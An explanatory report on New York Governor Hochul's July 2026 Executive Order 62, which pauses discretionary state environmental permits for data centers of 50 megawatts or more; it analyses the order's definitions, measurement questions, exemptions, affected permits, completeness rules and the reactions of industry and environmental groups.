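# New York's July 2026 pause on permits for large data centers: what Executive Order 62 covers and what it leaves open

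## What the order is and why the governor issued it

Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62, an instruction to New York's state agencies, on July 14, 2026. The order pauses certain state environmental permits for data centers that use, or could use, at least 50 megawatts of power, while a state agency studies how such facilities affect their surroundings. It does not ban construction outright.

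The order blocks only projects that still need one of the paused permits. It does not stop a project whose application the state had already found complete, or one that needs no such permit. Local governments can also keep issuing their own permits, according to the law firm summary in DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). The Associated Press story that ran as News 12's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026) omits these exceptions in its opening, which says that nobody can build a large data center in the state for up to a year.

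No other state has a pause of this kind. Maine's legislature passed a similar bill earlier in 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a data center in a town that had struggled since its mill closed. Linklaters (2026) counts more than 100 local pauses across the country. New York's Legislature had passed its own bill on June 4, with a lower threshold of 20 megawatts (Davis Polk, *New York State enacts data center moratorium*, 2026). Hochul's office said that bill was complex and needed more work, and chose an executive order because it could take effect at once.

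### Data centers and the 50-megawatt line

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computer servers that run around the clock to store and process data for services such as streaming video and chatbots. According to Scientific American's *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*, nearly all the electricity that reaches the computers turns into heat. Operators remove the heat with fans, pumps, chillers and cooling towers, which use more electricity and, in some designs, evaporate a lot of water. Most sites also keep backup diesel generators, which pollute the air when they run.

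"Hyperscale" is a loose trade term for the largest data centers. *New York Gov. Kathy Hochul announces moratorium on data centers* (Leib, 2026) describes them as sites that house thousands of servers, need a great deal of land, water and energy, and employ few people in the long run for their size. Hochul uses the word freely, but the pause applies only to projects that meet the order's own definition, which includes the 50-megawatt threshold.

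A megawatt (MW) is a unit of power, the rate at which electricity is used; 1,000 megawatts make a gigawatt. To turn a rate into an amount, multiply it by time. A data center that drew 50 MW in every hour of the year would use:

50 MW × 8,760 hours = 438,000 megawatt-hours, or 438 million kilowatt-hours.

For comparison, the average residential customer in New York used 571 kilowatt-hours a month in EIA's *2024 Average Monthly Bill*, a table from the federal Energy Information Administration. That makes 6,852 a year, and:

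438,000,000 ÷ 6,852 ≈ 64,000 households.

This is a little under 1% of the state's 7.4 million residential customers. The figure drops to about 43,000 with the national average of 855 kilowatt-hours a month, from EIA's *2023 Average Monthly Bill*, because New Yorkers use less electricity at home than most Americans. Both figures are upper limits, since a data center does not run at full capacity all year.

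The law firm Cuddy & Feder (2026) estimates that a 50 MW data center has at least 150,000 square feet of floor space, or about three and a half acres. Some proposed data centers are far larger.

The data center proposed at STAMP, an industrial park in Genesee County, would draw 500 MW. WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026) names it as a likely target of the pause.

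### Who does what

The order requires the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC), which issues the permits, to hold applications from covered data centers in abeyance, neither granting nor refusing them. The pause applies only to discretionary permits, which DEC may refuse or attach conditions to on its own judgment.

The Department of Public Service (DPS), which staffs the state's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission (PSC), must study how data centers affect energy demand, water, air, noise and disadvantaged communities. It must also take public comment and hold a hearing. The pause lasts until DPS submits the final study and its findings, which Hochul expects within a year.

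The legal basis for the study is the State Environmental Quality Review Act (SEQRA), which requires state and local agencies to examine an action's significant environmental effects before approving it or carrying it out. DPS will write a generic environmental impact statement (GEIS), which covers data centers as a class instead of one project at a time.

Hochul gave Empire State Development (ESD), the state's economic development agency, 60 days to publish guidance for localities that are bargaining with a developer over money, infrastructure or local hiring.

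The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO) is a non-profit company, not a state agency, that runs the high-voltage grid and the wholesale electricity markets. A developer who wants to connect a very large new user of electricity (a "large load") asks NYISO to study the effect on the grid. These requests form the interconnection queue. NYISO's *Power Trends 2026* (2026) explains that NYISO does not approve or site the projects. The connecting utility and the developer work out which upgrades the project needs and who pays for them. The order pauses DEC's permits but not NYISO's studies, so a project can keep its place in the queue while its permit application waits.

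### The reasons Hochul gave

The order opens with its reasons. *New York State E.O. 62* (ISOC LIVE, 2026) summarizes them, starting with the volume of requests for power. As of May 2026, data centers asking for nearly 12 gigawatts were in NYISO's queue, and more than 8 of those gigawatts had joined in 2025 alone. The requests equal more than a third of New York's actual peak demand in 2025, which was about 31.4 gigawatts by NYISO's figure.

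The state's grid has also been losing generating capacity. NYISO reports that since 2019, power plants with 4.4 gigawatts of capacity have shut down and only 2.9 gigawatts have come online. That lends some support to Hochul's remark, quoted by Leib, that large data centers threaten "to outpace our grid's capacity."

Another concern is that large water withdrawals could strain aquifers, rivers and public water systems while drought and pollution are already making clean fresh water scarcer. New Yorkers had also complained about living near data centers, including about noise, lighting and air quality.

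Of the governor's reasons, the one involving the most money is who pays for the grid. If a utility builds a substation and a power line for a data center that then cancels or opens at half the planned size, the utility will try to recover the cost through other customers' rates. Regulators call equipment left without its customer a stranded asset. Hochul said she refused to let such costs pass to New Yorkers, "who already pay too much for their utility bills." In April 2026 they were paying 56% more per kilowatt-hour than the national average, according to the Empire Center, a think tank that Leib cites.

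NYISO says, however, that the existing connection process generally charges developers for upgrades, not ratepayers at large. If so, the risk to ratepayers that worries Hochul probably lies mostly in what utilities build in advance based on forecasts, and in the new power supply that the extra demand would require.

### Why a request in the queue is not yet a project

Joining the queue means only that a developer has asked for a study, and the project may never get financing, permits, a building or tenants. On May 1, 2026, the queue held 51 large loads of all kinds, including chip factories, totaling 12,670 MW. NYISO had not yet finished the first engineering study for 33 of them, and only one was under construction. NYISO expects at most about 2,880 MW of that demand, or 23%, to be on the system by 2040.

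In July 2025 the queue held 29 projects totaling 6,055 MW, and NYISO expected 2,500 to 4,000 MW to be built by 2035. Over the next ten months the requests doubled, but NYISO did not raise its forecast.

The State Reliability Council, which sets reliability rules for New York's grid, lists each request individually. NYSRC (2026) listed 53 requests totaling 13,949 MW as of May 31. Those dated 2025 total about 8,700 MW, which fits the order's "more than eight" gigawatts once a few laboratories and other non-data-center loads are excluded. But two requests under the name St. Lawrence Infrastructure account for almost 2,800 MW of that total. Three more, called Arsenal Data Site 250, 500 and 1000, share a filing date and a transmission line. Three from Globe Digital Holdings, at 200 MW each, also share a filing date. The requests in each group may be stages of one campus, or alternatives of which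 the developer means to build only one, but the list does not make this clear. Four other requests have opening dates that had already passed.

So the 12 gigawatts are weak evidence that New York is about to see a lot of construction. They better support the worry about stranded costs, because a utility has trouble knowing what to build when its queue is full of uncertain requests.

On the same list, 46 of the 53 requests are for 50 MW or more, so the threshold excludes few of the projects in the queue. Hughes and Chayes (2026), in *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*, also report that the order covers most of the data center proposals pending in New York.

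### Objections, and the governor's reply

Business groups objected on the day of the signing, arguing mainly that companies would not wait out the pause. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, said that investment and jobs would "flow elsewhere rather than to New York." Stacey Sikes of the Long Island Association said that the global race for artificial intelligence would not stop while one state wrote rules.

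Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, objected more narrowly, to the length of the pause. Its president, Julie Samuels, welcomed the attention to energy and host communities, but WAMC quotes her as calling twelve months "far too long" because it encourages companies to leave instead of working with the state on solutions. Mark McManus, who heads the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, wanted guardrails but did not want work to stop. Ed Ra, the Republican leader in the Assembly, accepted the case for a deliberate approach but said New York's environmental reviews already cause delays and add costs.

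Bruce Blakeman, Hochul's Republican opponent in the November election, objected to the order, arguing that local governments should be free to make their own deals with technology companies when the economic benefits are large enough.

Hochul answered the charge of falling behind by saying, "We're doing it in a smart way." She told ABC News that New York wanted to be "the first to get it right" and that other states should follow. Companies would have to bring their own power or pay a premium to use the grid, and the pause would end once the new policy was in place. She is closer to Blakeman on local control than the campaign suggests, because she wants data centers only "in places that want them" and local zoning still applies. They differ over whether the state should set terms first.

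Her reply does not really answer the point about timing. A developer with sites in several states can move a project during a year's wait, however good the rules turn out to be, and those that already have financing may leave first. It is harder to say how much New York stands to lose. The critics gave no figures in the statements reported by WAMC and by Hughes and Chayes. The Associated Press notes that the state had not been a destination for the largest hyperscale centers, so the loss would fall mainly on future projects, most of which NYISO does not expect to be built anyway. Data centers also employ few people once they open, though that does not answer McManus, whose members would have built them.

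Environmental groups supported the pause, mostly as a first step. The New York League of Conservation Voters' *Getting Data Centers Right* argued that the state should set its expectations before construction begins instead of reacting project by project. The league's president, Julie Tighe, accepted that data centers are here to stay and asked for matching investment in renewable power, transmission and storage. Vanessa Fajans-Turner of Environmental Advocates NY said the study would give the state time to understand the industry's effects, but that lasting protections had to follow. Laura Shindell of Food & Water Watch credited the residents who had fought local proposals and pointed out that some of those data centers are too small for the order to cover.

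## How to tell whether a facility is covered

A project counts as a covered data center if it meets three tests, on equipment, service and size, and no exemption applies. Size decides most cases, because a building with 50 MW of servers will nearly always have the backup power or cooling that the order describes. The harder cases are sites close to 50 MW, campuses with several buildings or users, and computing that is neither storage nor a cloud service, such as cryptocurrency mining.

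### The three tests

The definition starts broadly, with any facility that houses servers or other computing or telecommunications equipment to store, process, distribute or manage data. A telephone exchange or an office server room would fit. Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *New York’s Data Center Moratorium* (2026), a law firm's guide to the order, quotes the three tests that narrow it:

- Equipment: the servers must be in facilities with uninterruptible power supplies (batteries that take over at once if the grid fails), specialized cooling for densely packed computers, or cybersecurity systems. The text joins these with "and/or", so one of them is enough.
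- Service: the servers must provide data storage, cloud computing (computing power that users reach over a network) or content delivery, such as streaming video. The users can be outside customers, affiliated companies or the owner's own staff, so a bank's private data center passes as easily as one that rents space to the public.
- Size: the test is whether they "consume or can consume 50 megawatts of energy or more."

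The service test describes data centers as "oftentimes" running around the clock. Davis Polk's paraphrase omits "oftentimes," which makes 24-hour operation look like a requirement. In the quoted text it is only a description, so shutting down for a few hours a day does not exempt a data center from the pause.

A project almost certainly has to pass all three tests, since the quoted text has an "and" before the last one. The words introducing the list, which Carter Ledyard & Milburn leaves out of its quotation, create some doubt. ISOC LIVE and Davis Polk both give them as "characteristics" that "include" the three items, and "include" often introduces examples. But if the items were only examples, 50 MW would be one too, and the pause could reach a 5 MW server hall. The law firms all treat 50 MW as a fixed threshold, and it is hard to see how the service test could be optional when it is in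 the same list.

### What "can consume" adds

The size test uses the words "can consume," so it counts the power a site could use once it is built. "Consume" alone would work for a running site but would make little sense for an application to build a new one, because a proposed data center uses no power yet. The wording also means that a developer cannot avoid the pause by promising to run a 60 MW site at 45 MW, or by pointing to low use in the early months, when tenants are still moving in.

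Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* omits the phrase and describes only data centers that "consume" 50 MW or more, so a reader who relied on it could wrongly conclude that a half-empty site is not covered. Phillips Lytle's *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026) quotes the longer wording, as Carter Ledyard & Milburn does.

A site whose transformers can carry only 45 MW cannot consume 50 MW. It is less clear how the order treats a site whose equipment could draw 60 MW but whose utility contract caps it at 45 MW. The accounts of the order give no rule for this case, and DEC might not accept the contract as proof because the owner could renegotiate it later. A developer who relies on such a cap would need DEC's view in writing.

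A site of exactly 50 MW meets the size threshold, because the quoted text of the order ends with "or more". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) uses both "50 megawatts or more" and "greater than 50 megawatts", and DLA Piper opens with "over 50 megawatts".

### Where to measure the 50 megawatts

"Megawatts of energy" is a loose phrase, since a megawatt measures power. Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review* writes "electric power" instead, which is the only sensible reading. The bigger gap is that none of the accounts reports where on the site to take the measurement. It could be:

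- the computing load, meaning the power that the servers, storage and network equipment draw;
- the whole-site load, which adds cooling, lighting and losses in the power equipment;
- the grid connection, meaning the most power that the utility's lines to the site are meant to deliver.

The choice of measure can determine whether a facility is covered. Suppose a site's servers draw 42 MW at full load, its cooling and other systems add 10 MW, and its developer has requested a 60 MW connection to leave room for growth. The computing load of 42 MW is below the threshold, but the total load of 52 MW and the requested connection of 60 MW are not.

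The law firms describe the measure differently. DLA Piper refers to an "energy-consumption threshold" for the facility, while Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* refers to facilities with "loads" of 50 MW or greater. Cuddy & Feder describes a need for at least 50,000 kilowatts of "continuous electricity", which suggests a steady draw rather than a brief peak. *What New York’s Data Center Moratorium Means for the Wider US Market* (2026), from the market research firm DC Byte, uses "actual or potential energy demand", which is closer to the order's own words. None of these firms explains its choice, so the differences probably come from loose summarizing.

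The Legislature's bill is more precise than the order. It sets its thresholds by "peak demand", as DLA Piper points out, and the text published by the New York State Senate also calls for a report on the "average and peak electric load" of the state's data centers, so the drafters evidently had the difference in mind. The order mentions neither a peak nor an average, though "can consume" suggests a maximum.

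The wording that Carter Ledyard & Milburn quotes suggests that the 50 MW figure covers only the computing load, because the servers and their "associated components" are what consume the power, while the cooling systems are part of the facilities around them. But the grid has to supply the chillers as well as the servers, so the order's purpose supports counting the whole site's load. Most of the law firms also apply the 50 MW figure to the data center or facility as a whole.

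The grid connection is the easiest figure for DEC to check, but a site that generates its own power could use 100 MW with a small connection or none at all. Hochul wants large data centers to bring their own power, so it would be odd to use a measure that exempts them from the pause for doing so.

The 50 MW threshold most likely applies to the maximum power the whole site could draw, but the quoted text doesn't settle the question. The choice of measure matters only if some of the three figures are below 50 MW and others are not, which a developer can check by calculating all three. If all are below 50 MW, the project is outside the pause, and if all are 50 MW or more, it meets the size threshold.

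### Adding buildings together

Facilities "located on the same site or contiguous sites" (sites that touch) can count as one data center. Without this rule, a developer could split a 120 MW campus into three 40 MW buildings on separate lots and keep each below the threshold. Phillips Lytle also reads the rule as treating a group of facilities on contiguous sites as one data center.

The quoted definition does not mention ownership. Read literally, it would count a new 30 MW data center together with an unrelated company's 30 MW data center next door, for a total of 60 MW. DEC might well decline to apply it that way, since the new data center's owner has no control over its neighbor. The accounts also do not define "contiguous". Lots that share a boundary clearly qualify, but it is uncertain whether lots on opposite sides of a public road do.

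### Expansions and phased building

The pause applies to the "construction or expansion" of a data center. If a site already has 50 MW or more, any expansion that needs one of the paused permits falls under the order, even an extra 2 MW, because the accounts mention no minimum size for an expansion.

Coverage is less certain for sites that would reach 50 megawatts only by expanding, because the count could include the whole enlarged site or only the new part. MeriTalk SLG, a news site on state and local government technology, describes the order as reaching "proposed or expanded data centers capable of consuming at least 50 megawatts", which counts the whole site. DC Byte writes of "new and expanded data center projects with 50 MW or more", which could mean the new part alone. Counting the whole site fits the definition better, because the definition is based on what a facility or group of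 facilities can consume and doesn't distinguish between old and new buildings.

Enlarging a site from below 50 MW to 50 MW or more looks a lot like constructing a data center, because the enlarged site would meet the order's definition of one. A lawyer could still argue that the work is not the expansion of a data center, since the original site was not yet a "data center" under the order.

Phased projects raise the same problem over a longer period. Suppose a developer plans 90 MW in three stages of 30 MW and applies only for the first, which is below the threshold on its own. If that stage includes a substation and wiring for all 90 MW, DEC could say that the site already "can consume" 90 MW. Even if DEC accepts the first stage as a 30 MW project, the second would bring the total to 60 MW and could be delayed until the pause ends. Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to check whether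 later changes to a project could require more environmental review, which is especially important for those who build in stages.

### The exemptions

The order does not cover facilities "primarily used for" manufacturing, research, education or medical care. ISOC LIVE gives the fullest version of this list, in which research includes bimedical and quantum computing research. Education includes facilities used by accredited New York colleges and universities, "to the extent they are engaging in academic research". It also includes Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that provides shared computers for AI research at New York universities.

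Some of the summaries are shorter or looser, and the differences could mislead:

- Greenberg Traurig's list leaves out manufacturing. ISOC LIVE, Davis Polk, DLA Piper and Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* all include it, so the omission is almost certainly a slip.
- Phillips Lytle exempts data centers that "support" manufacturing, research, education or medical care. That is wider than "primarily used for". A cloud company that rents some of its servers to hospitals supports medical care, but its data center is not primarily used for it.
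- MeriTalk SLG extends the exemption to facilities used for "quantum computing", where ISOC LIVE has "quantum computing research". A company that sells time on a quantum computer to businesses would be exempt on MeriTalk SLG's wording but would have a weaker case on ISOC LIVE's.

None of the accounts gives a percentage for "primarily". More than half is the natural starting point, but the result may depend on what is measured. A building could devote most of its floor space to a university and most of its power to a commercial tenant with more densely packed servers. Power seems the fairest basis, since the order uses it to define size, but DEC could also look at floor space, computing hours or the building's main purpose.

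The research exemption could become the most contested. Hodgson Russ calls it broad, and nothing in ISOC LIVE's summary limits it to universities or nonprofits. A company that develops AI models could argue that its largest computers are used only for research. If DEC accepted that argument, it would exempt many of the facilities that prompted the order, which lists AI computing as a cause of growing demand. DEC would probably want more than the label "research and development" before exempting a commercial AI site.

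### Worked cases

The cases below are invented. In each one, the project needs at least one of the paused permits. It also passes the equipment and service tests and has no exemption, unless the case raises one of those points.

| Illustration | Covered? | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Two adjoining 30 MW buildings | Yes, at 60 MW | Clear |
| Two 30 MW buildings a mile apart, with other owners' land between them | No, at 30 MW each | Fairly clear |
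| A site drawing 35 MW with a 60 MW connection | Depends on what its equipment could draw | A reading |
| A 40 MW site adding 15 MW | Probably, at 55 MW | A reading |
| A 70 MW campus: 40 MW for university research, 30 MW for a commercial tenant | Probably not | A reading |
| A 60 MW cryptocurrency mine, working for its owner | Probably not | A reading, and a doubtful one |
| A 60 MW site where a company trains its own AI models | Probably | A reading |

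The two buildings a mile apart are not covered because their sites do not touch. If one developer owned all the land between them and ran it as one campus, the buildings could be on "the same site" regardless of the distance between them, and their total would be 60 MW.

Whether the site drawing 35 MW is covered depends on more than its present use. If the owner has filled only part of the building, and the site would draw 55 MW with every planned server running, then it can consume more than 50 MW and meets the size test on the whole-site measure. If the planned equipment could never draw more than 45 MW, and the other 15 MW of the connection is spare, the site would meet the test only on the grid-connection measure. The owner would then have a good argument for staying outside the pause, though DEC might ask why the site needs a connection so much larger than its load.

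The site growing from 40 to 55 MW is probably covered because the definition counts everything on the site. If DEC counted only the 15 MW addition, the project would go ahead, and the site could grow far above 50 MW through a series of similar additions. That would defeat the purpose of covering expansions.

The mixed campus is outside the pause whether DEC assesses it as a whole or building by building. The university uses 40 of the 70 MW, or 57%, so if DEC assesses the campus as a whole, the campus's primary use is research and the exemption covers all of it, including the commercial tenant. If DEC assesses each building separately, the exemption removes the university's 40 MW, and the remaining 30 MW is below the threshold.

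If the shares are reversed, with 30 MW for the university and 40 MW for the tenant, the result depends on the method. Judged as a whole, the campus is mainly commercial, so all 70 MW count and the pause applies. If each building is judged separately, only the tenant's 40 MW count, and the pause does not apply. The phrase "to the extent they are engaging in academic research" gives the university some support for separating its share, but the rule that treats a group of buildings as one data center supports judging the campus as a whole. If the tenant had 55 MW and the university 15, the campus would be covered under both methods.

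The cryptocurrency mine is the hardest of these cases. Its computers compete to earn new coins by solving numerical puzzles, a method known as proof of work. This is data processing, so the mine fits the broad opening of the definition. But it is not obviously data storage, cloud computing or content delivery, so on a literal reading the mine fails the service test. A mine that rents its machines to customers over a network looks more like cloud computing and would have a weaker argument that it fails the test.

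In 2022 Hochul signed a two-year moratorium on air permits for fossil fuel power plants that supply proof-of-work mining, as Fortune (2022) reported. A miner could argue from this that the state names the industry when it wants to cover it, but the argument is weak because a law aimed at mining had to name mining, while the order deals with data centers in general. A miner also cannot be sure it is exempt because a 60 MW mine puts the same demand on the grid as any other 60 MW site, and DEC could read the word "include" to mean that the listed services are only examples.

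An AI company that trains models for its own use could make the same argument, since training is mostly calculation, but it is less convincing here. Training sites store very large amounts of data, the company's engineers usually reach the machines over a network as they would a cloud service, and the service test expressly includes "internal operations". The order's stated reasons also mention AI computing. If the site rents its computers to other AI companies, it provides cloud computing, and the argument has little basis.

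### What DEC can ask, and designing around the line

Before DEC declares an application complete, it may require the applicant to state in writing whether the project "relates to or involves" building or operating a data center, even if the application never uses that term. Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, argue that this power considerably extends the order's reach. It would let DEC identify a data center behind an application for a plain industrial building or a wetland crossing, for example. DEC does not have to use the power, though, and the accounts describe no standard form or formula for reporting megawatts. An applicant near the coverage threshold would do well to give the computing load, the whole-site load and the size of the grid connection, and to explain any differences between them.

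Davis Polk suggests that early-stage developers consider redesigning a project to stay below 50 MW or to fit an exemption. A smaller design works only if the site cannot use 50 MW or more, which requires smaller electrical equipment and probably a smaller grid connection. Moving half of the servers to the next lot does not bring a project below the threshold.

A redesign to 49 MW could also stop helping soon, because the Legislature's bill sets its threshold at 20 MW. Hochul has indicated that she will sign the bill, according to Earthjustice's *AI Data Centers Must Bring Their Own NEW, RENEWABLE Energy* (2026), a December 4 statement from the environmental law group.

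## Which permits stop and which applications go ahead

New York has no specific permit for data centers. A developer needs permits from DEC only for a project's particular effects, such as exhaust from backup generators or water taken from a lake, and each effect has its own permit. The pause therefore applies to each application separately. One covered data center might have three applications on hold while another of the same size needs no DEC permit that the order can pause.

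For a project that meets the size test and has no exemption, the law firm Foley & Lardner says the outcome depends on whether the project needs a discretionary DEC permit and, if so, whether DEC had found the application complete before July 14, 2026. If DEC had not, it must leave the application undecided until the pause ends. It must do the same with any application that arrives during the pause.

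### The permits a data center may need

The table lists the main types of permits under New York's environmental laws. "Yes" means the pause stops the application unless DEC had already found it complete.

| Permit | What triggers it | Does the pause stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Air permit | Generators or an on-site power plant with emissions too high for a registration | Yes |
| Air registration | Lower emissions from the same kinds of equipment | No |
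| Freshwater wetland permit | Building, filling or draining in a state-regulated wetland, or usually within 100 feet of one | Yes |
| Stream disturbance permit | Work on the bed or banks of a protected stream | Yes |
| Water withdrawal permit | Equipment able to take 100,000 gallons a day or more from a lake, river or aquifer | Yes |
| Individual discharge permit | Releasing cooling water or other wastewater into surface water or the ground | Yes |
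| Coverage under the construction stormwater permit | Disturbing an acre or more of soil | No, if the site qualifies for the general permit |
| Fuel tank registration | Storing more than 1,100 gallons of petroleum | No |

The "no" rows follow Davis Polk, which treats registrations and coverage under existing general permits as ministerial, meaning the official has no room for judgment. A general permit is a set of conditions that DEC writes in advance for a class of activity. The developer files a notice and agrees to follow the conditions, and DEC does not weigh the project's merits.

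Davis Wright Tremaine, however, lists stormwater permits among those the order may affect. The two firms' views may be compatible, because a site that does not qualify for the general permit needs an individual one, which is discretionary. Projects that do qualify could also be delayed. DEC's general permit for construction has normally required developers to obtain a project's other DEC permits before coverage begins, so a paused wetland application could prevent construction across the whole site.

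Backup generators show how much depends on design. DEC exempts an emergency engine from air permitting if it runs no more than 500 hours a year, but still counts the engine toward the site's total emissions. Suppose a site has 50 MW of diesel backup, and every engine just meets the federal "Tier 2" limit of 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned hydrocarbons per kilowatt-hour. At 500 hours a year, the engines could emit:

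50,000 kW × 500 hours × 6.4 grams = 160 million grams, or about 176 US tons.

Most of this would be nitrogen oxides. In most of the state, a site that could emit 100 tons of them a year is a major source and needs a full federal-style air permit from DEC. In and around New York City, the threshold is 25 tons. If the developer bought engines with exhaust treatment that removed 90% of the pollution, the total would drop to about 18 tons, and an upstate site might need only a registration.

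A data center that pumps water from a lake may need its own withdrawal permit, but one that buys water from a town generally does not, because the town holds the permit. Likewise, a site that sends its wastewater to a municipal sewer deals mainly with the sewer authority.

Whether a permit is "ministerial" is sometimes disputable. DEC once treated the first withdrawal permits for long-standing water users as ministerial because the statute entitled those users to a permit. A state appeals court disagreed in 2018 in *Sierra Club v. Martens*, a case about a power plant in Queens, because DEC still had discretion over the permit's conditions. A developer who relies on the ministerial label for anything other than a routine registration or general permit should therefore check how much discretion DEC has over the permit.

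### When an application is complete

Completeness means only that DEC has what it needs to start reviewing the merits. DEC can still refuse a complete application. The procedure comes from Article 70 of the Environmental Conservation Law, known as the Uniform Procedures Act, and from DEC's regulations in 6 NYCRR Part 621. They set these time limits:

- DEC has 15 calendar days from receiving an application to tell the applicant in writing whether it is complete. For some permits that DEC issues under federal programs, including major air permits and individual discharge permits, it has 60 days.
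- If something is missing, DEC must say what. A new period starts when the applicant supplies it.
- If DEC sends no notice in time, the law treats the application as complete.
- After completeness, DEC has 45 days to decide on a minor project and 90 days on a major one without a hearing. If there is a hearing, it must begin within 90 days, and the decision is due 60 days after DEC receives the full record.

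The 15-day limit rarely determines when a large project's application becomes complete, because SEQRA usually delays it. Under SEQRA's regulations, an application for a project that needs environmental review stays incomplete until the lead agency, which runs the review, either issues a negative declaration or accepts a draft environmental impact statement. A negative declaration is a formal finding that the project will have no significant environmental effects. Without one, the developer must write a draft statement that the agency accepts as adequate for public review. A 300 MW data center is much more likely to need the statement, which can take a year or more to prepare.

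A developer could therefore have filed every DEC form in 2025 and still have had an incomplete application on July 14, 2026, because a town planning board had not finished its part of the review. However, an accepted draft impact statement is enough for completeness if the rest of the application is in order.

DEC's letter to the applicant is the best proof that an application is complete. For major projects, DEC also publishes a notice of complete application in its online *Environmental Notice Bulletin*, so neighbors and lenders can check the date. It usually doesn't publish one for minor projects.

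Three kinds of application do not fit neatly into this test:

- Applications that DEC found complete on July 14 itself. ISOC LIVE gives the cutoff as "before the date of the order", which would make July 14 a day too late. Kosek and Lee write "as of the Order's signing", which might let in a decision made that morning.
- Applications that became complete by default because DEC missed its deadline. The order, in ISOC LIVE's account, asks whether DEC had "determined" completeness, and here DEC determined nothing. An applicant would argue that the statute's default has the same effect as a determination, and that an executive order cannot take it away.
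- Projects with several applications, only some of them complete. The order deals with applications, so DEC could go on processing a complete wetland application while it holds an air application for the same site. The developer might then have a wetland permit and no way to run the generators.

The pause probably bars project-specific SEQRA reviews for data centers temporarily where DEC leads the review. Beveridge & Diamond goes further than the other firms and reads the pause as barring these reviews in general. That is too broad, because a town board or county development agency often leads the review instead, and the order does not affect local approvals. If the local agency accepts a draft impact statement during the pause, the application is still subject to the pause, but DEC will have less to do when it ends.

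### DEC's question about data centers

DEC can ask applicants in writing whether their work involves a data center, which can reveal one behind an application for something else. ISOC LIVE and *New York Pauses NYSDEC Permitting with First Moratorium for Large Data Centers* (2026), a summary by the environmental consultancy Trinity Consultants, both call the answer a "condition precedent" to a finding of completeness, so once DEC asks, an application stays incomplete until the applicant answers. The applicant may be someone other than the developer, such as a utility that wants to run a power line across a stream and might have to say whether the line will serve a data center.

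Answering yes does not by itself bring an application under the pause. The question has no megawatt figure, so the operator of a 10 MW data center would also have to answer yes, and DEC would then need to determine whether the site meets the 50 MW threshold. Wrongly answering no is risky because Part 621 lets DEC suspend or revoke a permit that rests on a materially false statement.

The question may also serve to delay the 45- and 90-day limits, which start only when an application is complete. If DEC misses a limit, applicants for many permits can send a formal notice, and the law treats the permit as granted if DEC does not decide within five working days. DEC could face this if it held a complete application. An unanswered question keeps the application incomplete, but a developer can answer in a day. After that, DEC has to rely on the order to justify the delay, and whether the governor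 may suspend permit processing at all is a separate legal question.

### What the pause leaves alone

Local governments can still grant or refuse zoning changes, site plan approvals, special use permits and building permits. But a local approval does not replace a state one, so a town may approve a 200 MW campus that the developer cannot yet build because it needs a state wetland permit.

Permits that DEC issued before July 14 also stay in force, since the order deals with applications. Each permit covers only what it describes, so a developer who enlarges the building or changes the cooling system may need a permit modification. DEC could treat that request as a new application for a data center.

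The governor cannot pause federal permits, but one of them depends on a decision by DEC. A developer who wants to fill federally protected wetlands or streams needs a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers, and the Clean Water Act requires the state to certify first that the work will meet its water quality standards. DEC makes that certification, and the order appears to cover it because it involves judgment. Under the same act, a state loses the right to decide on a request if it does not act within a reasonable time, at most one year. DEC therefore cannot safely leave a request undecided for the whole pause. It would have to refuse the request or persuade the applicant to withdraw it and file again later.

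### Renewals

It is unclear whether the pause covers permit renewals. Kosek and Lee, of the law firm Anderson Kill, note that the order does not address renewed or reissued permits for projects under construction, and they find nothing in the text that extends the pause to such permits. But they warn that DEC may read the order more broadly, and they advise builders to ask DEC about each permit.

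Their reading is most convincing for operating permits. The order covers permits for the construction or expansion of a data center, and renewing an air permit for generators already running authorizes neither. The reading is less convincing for a wetland permit that expires halfway through construction. The developer has to apply for a new permit, which would still be for construction, and DEC could not have found that application complete before July 14 if the developer had not yet filed it.

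The Legislature's bill exempts renewals and reissuances, along with projects that have already broken ground. DLA Piper notes that the order does not protect construction already under way and applies based only on the status of the DEC application. DEC could infer that the governor left out the exemption for renewals on purpose, but it is at least as likely that the drafters did not think about them, since the order mostly concerns projects that do not exist yet.

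The State Administrative Procedure Act may protect permit holders whose renewals are on hold. If the holder of a permit for a continuing activity files a sufficient renewal application on time, the old permit remains in force until the agency decides, which could mean for as long as the pause lasts. For most DEC permits, "on time" means at least 30 days before expiry, and for the main federal-program permits it means at least 180 days. A holder who files late or asks for a materially different project cannot count on this protection.

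### Large data centers that need no DEC permit

A developer can sometimes avoid needing discretionary DEC permits. For example, a 100 MW data center might be built on an old factory site with no wetlands or streams. It would use the town's water and sewer, draw its power from the grid and have backup engines clean enough to need only a registration. Its construction would qualify for the general stormwater permit. DEC would then have no application to hold, even though the data center is twice the size threshold.

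In a November 5 statement, readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026), Earthjustice warned that even the largest data centers can "evade State permitting", depending on where and how developers build or expand them. Earthjustice and 23 other groups asked the PSC to have the statewide study evaluate a mandatory permit for every new or expanding data center. The statement names no data center that has avoided permitting and doesn't estimate how many could.

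The gap is probably narrower for the largest sites, which tend to need more land, longer power lines and far more backup power. It also favors some designs the state should want, such as cleaner engines and cooling that uses little water. A mandatory permit would close the gap. The study could recommend one, but the Legislature would probably have to create it, because DEC's permits are based on statutes.

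### STAMP, Genesee County

Stream Data Centers' planned 500 MW data center at STAMP is the clearest candidate for the pause among the well-known proposals. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) puts the cost at $19.4 billion. Asked about the project, a Hochul staff member told Axios that the administration expected the order to affect projects that "still need" discretionary DEC permits.

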